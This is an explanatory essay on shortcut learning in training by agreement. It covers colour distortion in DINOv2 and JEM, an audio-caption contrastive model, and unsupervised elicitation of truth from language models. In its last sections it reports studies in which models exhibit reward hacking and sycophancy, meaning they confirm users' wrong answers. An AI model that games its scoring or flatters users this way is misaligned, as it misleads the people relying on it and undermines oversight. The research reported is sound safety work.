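Most developers still use colour distortion, but whether it is needed depends on the method. DINOv2, a widely used self-supervised model from Meta, lost only one point of accuracy when researchers trained it on 142 million photographs with cropping alone. JEM, a method that another Meta team published in October 2026, lost eight points when trained on a dataset of about 14 million without its colour changes and blur. More data seems to reduce the need for colour distortion, as does making the network match things that are hard to match by colour.

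### How DINOv2 learns

Like BYOL, DINOv2 trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Both are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small square patches and compute a representation for each patch and another for the whole picture. Training combines three losses:

- The image-level loss. The teacher looks at a large crop and gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of categories, which have no meaning fixed in advance. The student has to give the same probabilities from another crop of the photograph, often a small one.
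- The masked-patch loss. The student sees a large crop with some patches hidden, and has to predict the teacher's categories for the hidden patches. The teacher sees the whole crop.
- A spreading loss, which pushes apart pictures whose representations lie close together.

If the teacher gives category $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the student gives it $q_k$, the image-level loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

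Colour could be a shortcut in DINOv2 too. The teacher might use one category for mostly green pictures and another for blue and yellow ones, and the student could then often predict the teacher's category from the colours of a small crop. DINOv2 keeps the categories about equally full, which prevents the networks from putting every picture in the same one but not from sorting pictures by colour.

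### Giving every view the same colours

Moutakanni and colleagues, whose 2024 paper came up earlier for its remark about colour histograms, retrained DINOv2 under four conditions:

| Condition | Colour distortion | Random resizing of crops | Do the views' colours still match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Different for each view | Yes | Not reliably |
| Shared | Same for all views of a picture | Yes | Yes |
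| Crop and resize | None | Yes | Yes |
| Crop only | None | No | Yes |

The shared condition directly tests the shortcut explanation. The network still sees a picture in new colours each time it comes up, but all the views of that picture change in the same way, so colour is as good a clue to which views match as it would be without distortion.

The colour histogram may even be a better shortcut when both views get the same distortion. Two beach photographs with similar blues and yellows will usually get different hue shifts, which makes them easier to tell apart. The shared distortion is then a bit like the random number that both views share in RandBit. If DINOv2 were as prone to shortcuts as SimCLR, one would expect sharing the distortion to do serious damage.

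DINOv2 lost very little ImageNet accuracy when its views shared a distortion, as the table shows in points. The third column is included only as an illustration. It gives the number of times each photograph would come up in a run that draws 1.5 billion photographs, the number the JEM team used to train a network with a billion parameters.

| Training data | Photographs | Appearances of each photograph | Cost of sharing |
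|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (the usual ImageNet) | 1.3 million | about 1,200 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-22k | 14 million | about 110 | 1.0 |
| LVD-142M | 142 million | about 11 | 0.4 |

For comparison, SimCLR with cropping loses more than 20 points when colour distortion is removed. When views share the same distortion, it no longer makes colour an unreliable clue or trains the network to give the same output for different colours. Losing both of these possible benefits lowered DINOv2's score by at most 1.3 points. Colour matching can't have been much of a problem for DINOv2 in these runs, unless sharing the distortion also had some benefit that offset the harm.

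On the largest dataset, cropping alone scored 83.4%, compared with 84.4% for the original recipe. Judging by the shared condition, about 0.4 points of the drop come from no longer distorting the two views independently, and the other 0.6 from removing the distortions altogether and no longer resizing the crops at random.

The masked-patch loss probably narrows the gap between cropping alone and the original recipe. Without it, the gap grew from 1.0 to 1.9 points, with cropping alone scoring 82.1% and the original recipe 84.0%. But 82.1% is still very good for a network that could, in principle, have matched its crops by colour.

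### More photographs or more versions of each?

Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging the dataset. A network trained on the same photograph of a spaniel 1,200 times can start to learn details specific to that photograph, and changing the colours each time makes this harder. With 142 million photographs, the network is trained on each one far less often and has many other spaniels to learn from, so augmentation helps less.

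This explains why sharing a distortion does so little harm, since a shared distortion still adds variety. It also fits the finding that sharing does less harm as the dataset grows, though the figures are small and I expect some of the difference between 1.3 and 1.0 to be chance.

 

The three datasets differ in more than size, however. The images in LVD-142M were chosen partly for their resemblance to those in established datasets, including ImageNet. Choices like this can matter more than the number of images. For DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, Siméoni and colleagues compared several training sets in shorter runs. A raw pool of about 17 billion Instagram images gave 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet, while a curated mixture about a tenth of that size gave 87.2%. The choice of images in the larger datasets could therefore partly explain why sharing lowers accuracy less with them.

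Colour distortion can also affect training indirectly, through data curation. Siméoni and colleagues used DINOv2's representations to group the images in their pool and draw a balanced selection. DINOv2's standard recipe includes colour distortion, so the distortion had some influence on which images the new network saw.

A model may not need a large dataset to do well without colour distortion. With suitable settings, DINOv2 reached 78.7% on ImageNet-1k with cropping and resizing but no colour distortion, while BYOL scored only 59.4% on the same photographs with cropping alone. The number of photographs therefore doesn't explain the gap, but it is hard to say what does, because the two methods differ in their losses, in the type of network and in how they cut their crops.

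### When the learning rate looks like a shortcut

Before getting 78.7%, Moutakanni and colleagues got 49.6% in the same condition, using settings tuned for large datasets. From that result alone, someone might well have concluded that DINOv2 needs colour distortion on small datasets because it otherwise matches crops by colour.

| Settings for cropping and resizing on ImageNet-1k | Accuracy (%) |
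|---|---|
| Tuned for large datasets | 49.6 |
| Same, with a different learning rate | 74.2 |
| Tuned for small datasets | 78.7 |

Changing the learning rate alone recovered 24.6 points, and changing the other settings added another 4.5. The views were equally easy to match by colour in all three runs. So a low score without colour distortion doesn't show that colour was the cause, because the network may have trained badly.

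The same doubt applies to older experiments. SimCLR's 33.1% with cropping alone might have been higher if the settings had been chosen for that condition. Tuning seems unlikely to close a 23-point gap, but closing a 29-point gap would have seemed unlikely for DINOv2 too. This objection is weaker for the planted-feature tests, because accuracy fell step by step as the experimenters added information to an otherwise unchanged task.

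The DINOv2 results also don't show that the original explanation was wrong about SimCLR. SimCLR has to tell individual pictures apart, while DINOv2 has to assign pictures to categories and predict hidden patches. In the usual DINOv2 recipe, eight of the ten crops each cover only 5% to 32% of the photograph, and the colours of such a small piece are often a poor guide to the colours of the whole. Testing the dataset-size explanation on SimCLR would mean training it on 142 million photographs with shared distortions.

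### A method that still needs distortion

*Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with its method, JEM. (Maxime Oquab also worked on the 2024 study.) JEM has a student and an averaged teacher, like DINOv2, but no representation of the whole picture. It compares the two networks' outputs patch by patch where their crops overlap.

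The team removed parts of the procedure that creates the views, one at a time, and used each version to train a network with about 300 million parameters on ImageNet-22k. The first score is accuracy on ImageNet, using a classifier slightly more flexible than a linear one. The second score measures how well each pixel in the ADE20K dataset is labelled with what it shows. For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap by the area covered by either, then averages over the classes.

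| Version | ImageNet (%) | ADE20K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8 | 48.1 |
| No small crops | 81.2 | 46.2 |
| No hidden patches | 82.3 | 45.3 |
| Student and teacher crops fully overlapping | 82.8 | 46.6 |
| No colour jitter, greyscale, blur or solarisation | 74.8 | 31.4 |

Most of the changes made little difference, but removing the distortions lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 8.0 points and the score for labelling pixels by about a third. Seitzer and colleagues believe the distortions train the network to ignore pixel-level details, so that it learns meaningful features "instead of a shortcut solution".

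Their list of settings gives all four distortions a probability of zero in this version, so the views had no distortion. But they call it the version without *independent* augmentations, which sounds like the shared condition in the DINOv2 study.

### Why JEM's views are easier to match

JEM's cropping is unusual because it cuts the student's and teacher's crops along the same grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches, laid over one resized region of the photograph. It also mirrors either all the views of a photograph or none of them. Without colour distortion, the two networks therefore receive the same pixels wherever their crops overlap, and all 768 colour values in each shared patch are identical.

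The mathematics behind JEM shows why this is a problem. Write $X_T$ for the teacher's view, $X_S$ for the student's view, $R$ for the student's representation and $T$ for the categories that the teacher assigns to the patches. The method starts from the bound

$$I(R;T) \ge I(X_T;T) - \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(T \mid X_T)\,\|\,q(T \mid X_S)\big)$$

where $p$ is the teacher's distribution over the categories and $q$ is the student's prediction of it. The first term on the right is how much the categories reveal about the teacher's view. The second is the mismatch between the two networks, which is zero when the student predicts the teacher's distribution exactly. Training tries to keep the first term high and the second low.

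If the teacher sorted patches by average colour into JEM's 4,096 categories, with the same number in each, each patch's category would carry 12 bits of information about the view, the maximum for 4,096 categories. The student could work out the same average for a visible patch from its pixels, so the mismatch would be zero, and no way of recognising objects could do better for that patch.

Independent distortions spoil this solution by making the average colour of a patch differ between the views. But when the pixels are identical, the networks could also use other cues, such as a faint edge, the grain of the image or the exact brightness in one corner of the patch. JEM's result is evidence for some kind of pixel-level shortcut, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from colour, because the team removed blur and solarisation at the same time.

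DINOv2 avoids much of this problem. Its image-level loss compares whole crops that are cut and resized separately. In its masked-patch loss, the student and teacher receive the same distorted crop, so their colours always match, even in the original recipe. But this loss counts only the patches masked in the student's input, so the student has to infer them from their surroundings and can't copy their pixel values.

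JEM's loss includes both visible and hidden patches. Leaving out the visible ones might prevent copying, but when Seitzer and colleagues did this with the distortions still in place, the scores fell to 70.8% and 28.1%. They suggest that the visible patches keep each representation tied to its position in the image.

The result also shows that an averaged network isn't enough to protect against shortcuts when the views are this easy to match. JEM's teacher is an average of its student, and JEM still did much worse without colour distortion.

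### How far the JEM result can be trusted

Some of the eight points may be due more to the settings than to a shortcut. When Seitzer and colleagues removed the averaging of the teacher, they also had to adjust the terms that prevent collapse, because the network otherwise got stuck early in training. For the run without distortions, they list changes only to the four probabilities. A different learning rate helped DINOv2, so a version of JEM tuned for undistorted pictures might score well above 74.8%.

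A larger dataset might help too. The team also trained JEM on about 140 million photographs and trained networks with up to seven billion parameters, but always used distortion. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether a larger network would need distortion less.

Results from the smaller network don't always hold for larger ones. One of JEM's losses encourages the network to preserve the similarities between patches. Removing it from the 300-million-parameter network lowered the score by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 0.1 on ADE20K. In a network with over a billion parameters, the same loss raised the ADE20K score by 2.7 points, because without it the patches' representations became more and more alike during training. The benefit of colour distortion could also grow or shrink with network size.

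Training JEM with the same distortion applied to both views would help decide between the two explanations. If distortion helps mainly by adding variety, this should restore most of the lost accuracy. It should restore very little if distortion helps by making the pixels differ between views, because overlapping patches would still be identical.

### What developers use now

Colour distortion remains standard in methods that compare views. *T-REGS* (2025) describes SimCLR's augmentation protocol as "now commonly used" in this kind of learning. Like SimCLR, it applies colour jitter to 80% of views and converts 20% to grey, but it also adds solarisation. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) uses the same proportions for jitter and grey.

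The jitter has become gentler, though. *Rectified LpJEPA* sets brightness, contrast and hue jitter to half of SimCLR's full-strength values, and saturation jitter to a quarter. The largest hue shift is 36 degrees instead of 72, so two views of a photograph differ less in hue than in SimCLR, unless one of them is grey.

DINOv3 also uses colour distortion. *Growing to See* (2026) followed DINOv3's public recipe for ImageNet and lists colour jitter, greyscale conversion, blur and solarisation among its steps. Siméoni and colleagues tested their choice of training data and several other parts of the method, but they don't seem to have published a comparison with and without colour distortion. DINOv3's high accuracy therefore shows that very large models trained on very large datasets can perform well with colour distortion, but not whether the distortion helps.

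Some methods that predict hidden patches have adopted distortion too. *PhiJEPA* (2026) applies jitter, greyscale conversion, blur, solarisation and random noise, and all the views share the same grid of patches, much as in JEM. PhiJEPA's jitter changes brightness, contrast and saturation but not hue.

*LeJEPA* (2025) uses no negatives, predictor or averaged teacher, and its loss has just two terms. One pulls the outputs for all views of a picture towards the average output for its large crops. The other penalises the outputs if their distribution along randomly chosen directions departs from a standard normal distribution. Public code for LeJEPA still includes colour jitter and greyscale conversion.

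The second term in *LeJEPA* prevents the outputs from bunching together or leaving some directions unused. The paper describes this as eliminating "collapsed shortcut solutions", which are a different problem from the colour shortcut. As with Barlow Twins, an encoder could still do well on both terms using only colour. In Patil and Wang's microscope experiments, shared noise harmed LeJEPA about as much as SimCLR.

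The published tests of LeJEPA vary the number of views, the batch size, the network and many other settings, but apparently not the colour distortion. In these tests, a lower training loss goes with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, or nearly 0.99 after adjusting for the relative weight of the two terms of the loss. Robinson and colleagues found the reverse with SimCLR on artificial images. But the LeJEPA runs differed in settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, so the correlation may not hold when the colour distortion is removed.

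For ordinary photographs, developers have little reason to stop using colour distortion. It takes little computing time, and the original recipe, which includes it, still did best in the DINOv2 study, even with 142 million pictures. Being able to leave it out matters more for X-rays or microscope slides, where changing the colour or brightness may remove what a doctor is looking for.

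## What does the colour shortcut show about training by agreement in general?

Training by agreement rewards any signal that related inputs share, as long as the signal also satisfies the rest of the objective. Whether the network learns the intended signal depends on how easily it can compute that signal and on what else the inputs share. Experiments with audio and language models show much the same pattern, except that in language models the intended signal is sometimes the easiest to find.

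### The general claim

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the common part of such objectives as

$$\mathbb{E}\; d\big(f(x,\tau_1),\, f(x,\tau_2)\big)$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are two ways of altering or presenting an input $x$, $f$ is what the network computes from it, and $d$ is a distance. The two versions might be crops of a photograph or two wordings of a question.

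Most methods rule out constant outputs by adding a second requirement, such as SimCLR's negatives or the uncorrelated outputs of Barlow Twins. None of these requirements specifies what the outputs should represent.

The colour case should carry over to another method when:

- the related inputs reliably share some signal besides the intended one
- this signal varies enough across the data to meet the second requirement
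- the network can compute it at least as easily as the intended feature
- once the network uses it, learning anything more would lower the loss only slightly

If one of these conditions fails, the shortcut should be weaker or absent. Colour distortion targets the first. The fourth fails when the training task needs more than a match, as with the autoencoder that had to redraw digits. The third is hard to check before training because it depends on the network and what it has already learned. The claim therefore helps to identify possible shortcuts, but it can't predict which signal a network will use.

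### Words and emotions in recordings

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, the audio paper from August 2026, tests the claim on a model that matches recordings with captions using a contrastive loss. The model builds on a frozen network for text and pictures, and training changes only the parts that handle sound. The paper evaluates the result with two labelled tests, identifying which of 35 keywords a speaker says and which emotion the voice expresses.

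Adding more than 220,000 recordings of speech to the training data greatly improved the first score and lowered the second. Further training on either of two smaller collections then had very different effects:

| Training data | Keywords (%) | Emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before adding speech | 13.3 | 34.8 |
| After adding speech | 89.4 | 21.1 |
| Then 7,442 acted sentences | 84.5 | 50.8 |
| Then 29,428 recordings with emotional captions | 92.9 | 21.0 |

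The last two rows each come from 2.6 passes over the collection. Every caption in the larger collection names an emotion or a sound such as laughter, yet the emotion score didn't change.

The difference seems to come from what else the captions describe. A typical caption in the larger collection describes a man yelling with ducks nearby. Few other recordings include ducks, so the model can match this one without using the voice. In the smaller collection, 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions. If all sentences are equally common, recognising the sentence can lower the loss by at most about $\ln 12$, or 2.48, and many negatives still have the same sentence. Recognising the emotion as well can lower it by up to another $\ln 6$, or 1.79.

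The paper then tested this explanation by keeping the larger collection's audio the same and changing its batches or captions. Grouping similar scenes into the same batch made the negatives harder, but emotion accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. Replacing the 25,392 different captions with 16 that gave only the tone of voice raised emotion accuracy from 22.1% to 31.0%, averaged over three runs. Keyword accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.3%.

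*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* concludes that a contrastive model learns an attribute only when it can't separate the negatives without it. But the new captions also changed the positive pairs. A recording and its caption used to share the source of the sound, such as ducks, and now share only the emotion. Colour distortion similarly stops two crops from sharing the same colours. The one experiment that changed only the negatives showed no improvement, although its captions may still have been too easy to tell apart. Whether the change in the positives or the negatives mattered, the model needed training data in which the easier clues were not enough.

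The size of the effect is less certain. The comparisons in the table are single runs, and the emotion test uses acted speech with fixed wording, much like the collection that helped most. On improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%. The captions are also effectively labels, since each was assigned based on an emotional keyword in the original.

### Searching a language model for the truth

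A language model can produce false statements even when it has the information to answer correctly, for instance because it imitates common misconceptions. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search, a method that tries to read the answers from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, rather than from its output. The method uses no labels in training.

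It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which here is a small linear classifier, converts the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. The loss for a question is

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. Setting both to 0.5 would also make it zero without indicating which is true, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards 0.

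The obvious shortcut is to detect only whether a text ends in "Yes". A probe that does this gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ every time, so its loss is zero and it answers yes to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations, and do the same for the "No" texts. From the adjusted activations $\tilde\phi$, the probe computes a score $\theta \cdot \tilde\phi + b$, where $\theta$ and $b$ are learned, and converts it to a probability. Because the subtraction makes $\theta \cdot \tilde\phi$ average zero in both groups, the average score is $b$ in both, and no probe can score every "Yes" text high and every "No" text low.

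This step makes the last word less useful as a shortcut, roughly as colour distortion does for colour. Burns and colleagues could anticipate the problem because they had added the last word themselves. The SimCLR team had to infer the colour shortcut from poor results, since colour is already part of a photograph.

Across five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after an adjustment to balance their answers, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Contrast-consistent search also remained accurate when Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. In the model this affected most, accuracy from direct questioning fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while accuracy from contrast-consistent search rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method's loss does not determine which of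 the probe's two answers means yes. Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss is not specific to truth. If $h$ is any yes-or-no property of a question $q$, such as whether it has an even number of letters, then a probe with $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1-h(q)$ has zero loss. The first term is $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$, and the second is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected loss, says that for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss.

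These theorems show that bad solutions exist, as does the proof by Robinson and colleagues that an ideal encoder can ignore any chosen feature. The theorems don't show that training finds these solutions, or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested that separately.

In one experiment, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, was asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and each prompt ended at random with "Banana" or "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Two standard methods for finding the main divisions in data, principal component analysis and k-means, separated the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search did the same, depending on their random starting weights.

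Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give them the same probability and have a high loss. To get a low loss, the probe has to detect a combination, such as "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative".

A more natural distraction was a sentence saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may not have represented it as an opinion, since they only needed to detect whether the proposed answer repeated Alice's word. In a subtler version, the prompt said only that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted Alice's answers in that case, while the other two methods mostly didn't.

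A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the right answers could still be read from the activations. The objects in photographs with planted digits could still be read too. Principal component analysis, which has no consistency loss, gave similar answers to contrast-consistent search. The answers from both methods may therefore depend mostly on which feature stands out in the activations.

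*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) extends the subtraction, because the most prominent feature left after it needn't be knowledge. The extended method groups the pairs by their activations, then subtracts the averages within each group. If the groups are the bananas and the sheds, this removes the combination described above, by the same argument as for "Yes" and "No". If the groups happened to separate questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no, it would remove the truth as well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried the method on some of their tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and didn't think it changed their conclusions.

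### Answers that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, ask for a stronger kind of agreement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that maximises

$$\alpha \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I$$

Here $P$ is the language model's probability for label $y_i$ on example $x_i$, $I$ is the number of logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Giving every example the same label would also make the sum high, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as true.

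The results were far better than those of contrast-consistent search. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last column is for models trained on labels from outside:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful reply (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

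The outside labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual people's judgements for the third. Wen and colleagues also used their method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

They then designed a task to make the method fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun, and the model had to pick it without being told the rule. It did no better than chance. The rule is coherent, but the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with good poetry, so the search doesn't favour this rule over other coherent ones.

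Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical account of training by agreement in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives them, and argue that the supervision in these methods comes from the model's earlier training. Their theory predicts that the methods succeed when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the right answers. Agreement can then bring out what the model has learned about truth, helpfulness or good poetry, but it can't supply a preference that the model has no reason to hold.

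The good scores may also be partly due to the tasks. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that much simpler methods did nearly as well on some of them. On the task of choosing the more helpful reply, showing the model a single example with a random label came within one point of showing it several with correct labels.

Canavan and colleagues made the maths tasks harder by adding distractions to the solutions that had nothing to do with whether they were correct. They tested contrast-consistent search, other probes and a variant of internal coherence maximisation that takes less compute. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

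Another test used political statements whose factual accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods still gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The conditions listed above seem to apply here, except that what matters is how prominent a feature is in a trained model rather than how easy it is to learn.

### Making a model agree with itself

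Developers can also train a language model directly to be more consistent. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) argues that this could make models more robust and predictable, though it doesn't call for perfect consistency. To test what such training does to faulty models, Africa and Mani trained open models to have a known fault, then applied one of seven consistency methods.

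When models were trained on their own selected or revised answers, reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) decreased in 63% of runs. Sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong answer, decreased in only 25% of runs and usually got worse. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it takes much the same form everywhere, whereas reward hacking varies from case to case.

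Their control experiment supports only half of this. Training a model on one of its own answers per question, with no selection for consistency, reduced reward hacking about as often. It didn't increase sycophancy, so the increase does seem to come from the selection or revision. The increase was large only in models without the usual training from human feedback. For Llama models with that training, the average change was close to zero.

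Consistency is still useful evidence of correctness. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave two recent models finance questions in several versions, such as reworded or with the options reordered. About 34% of answers were wrong when the model's replies varied a lot, compared with 6% when they were highly consistent. But consistent replies were so common that they accounted for 60% of all errors. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. Comparing the two models doesn't solve this, because both were wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, while independent errors would have given about 45. The excess is presumably in part because some questions are hard for any model.

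### Finding a shortcut without labels

The SimCLR team used linear evaluation on labelled photographs to discover that cropping alone had a weakness and to choose colour distortion as the remedy. The audio study also depended on labels. Anyone who looked only at the keyword scores would have seen a gain of 76 points and no sign of a problem.

The rotation test that Reed and colleagues used needs no human labels, but they knew it was a good substitute for labelled scores because they had compared the two. Nobody can make that comparison without trusted labels.

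Even deciding when to stop is difficult. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran internal coherence maximisation on the task of choosing helpful replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They could see the peak only because they had the right answers to check the labels against.

An experimenter can test a method without labels by planting a cue, such as the word "Banana", in some of the prompts. The experimenter knows which prompts contain the cue, and so can measure how often the predictions follow it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend such tests as sanity checks. Failing one shows that a method can be distracted by an irrelevant cue, but passing is only weak evidence that it would resist a more prominent one. Someone who had tried only extra punctuation on the maths solutions would have found most methods fairly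 robust, and would have missed the larger effect of a character's opinion.

Another approach is to change only one suspected cue, for example by recolouring a crop or reversing Alice's opinion, and see whether the output changes. This tests the trained system on the cue that worries people, but somebody has to think of the cue first. Doersch and colleagues didn't expect their network to locate patches by the colour fringes of camera lenses. A cue may also be partly legitimate, since an expert's opinion is evidence about the answer and colour is evidence about a flower. An output that stays the same can still be wrong, as the finance questions show.

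Developers can also train a model to ignore the cue. In a method that Africa and Mani tested, the model first answers a plain maths question, then learns to give the same answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The method relies on the first answer being good. In models that were already sycophantic, it raised sycophancy by 10 points on average, although the effect varied too much between runs to be statistically clear. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to the fault already being present in many of the plain answers.

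Easier questions with known answers provide some real supervision. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell harmless computer commands from malicious ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. On the political statements, the probe followed political leaning, as most of the other methods did.

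A more basic weakness of easy questions is that rival signals often lead to the same answers. Most people know that 7 is larger than 5, so a probe that had learned what most people believe would answer that question correctly, as would one that had learned what is true. The two probes would differ only on harder questions, where people are sometimes wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many different groups, so there may be many such rival signals.

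Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend checking a small labelled sample in each new field before relying on agreement there. If experts check 200 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the error rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. This check works for finance exams, where experts can determine the correct answers. No such sample is available for questions that nobody can yet answer reliably, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could keep failing unnoticed until the consequences were serious.
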